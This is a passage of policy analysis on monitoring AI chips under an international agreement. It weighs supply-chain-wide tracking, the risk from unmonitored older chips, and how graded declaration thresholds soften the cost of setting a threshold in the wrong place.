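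The case for covering the whole supply chain is that nobody knows which chips will matter in five years, and a production record does not require anyone to predict it. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total, so old and stray chips remain a problem however many new ones the authority tracks. Koopmanschap and Barten think that acquiring chips outside an agreement gets easier as the number needed falls, but that tracking does not fundamentally fail at any cluster size they can quantify.

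A badly placed threshold does the least harm in a graded scheme. If the line between the upper tiers is set at 750 H100s but should have been at 500, the owners in between have still declared their sites and totals every year, so the authority knows which sites to visit. Under a single threshold, it would know nothing about them. The drawbacks are that the law is more complicated and owners have two thresholds to stay under instead of one.
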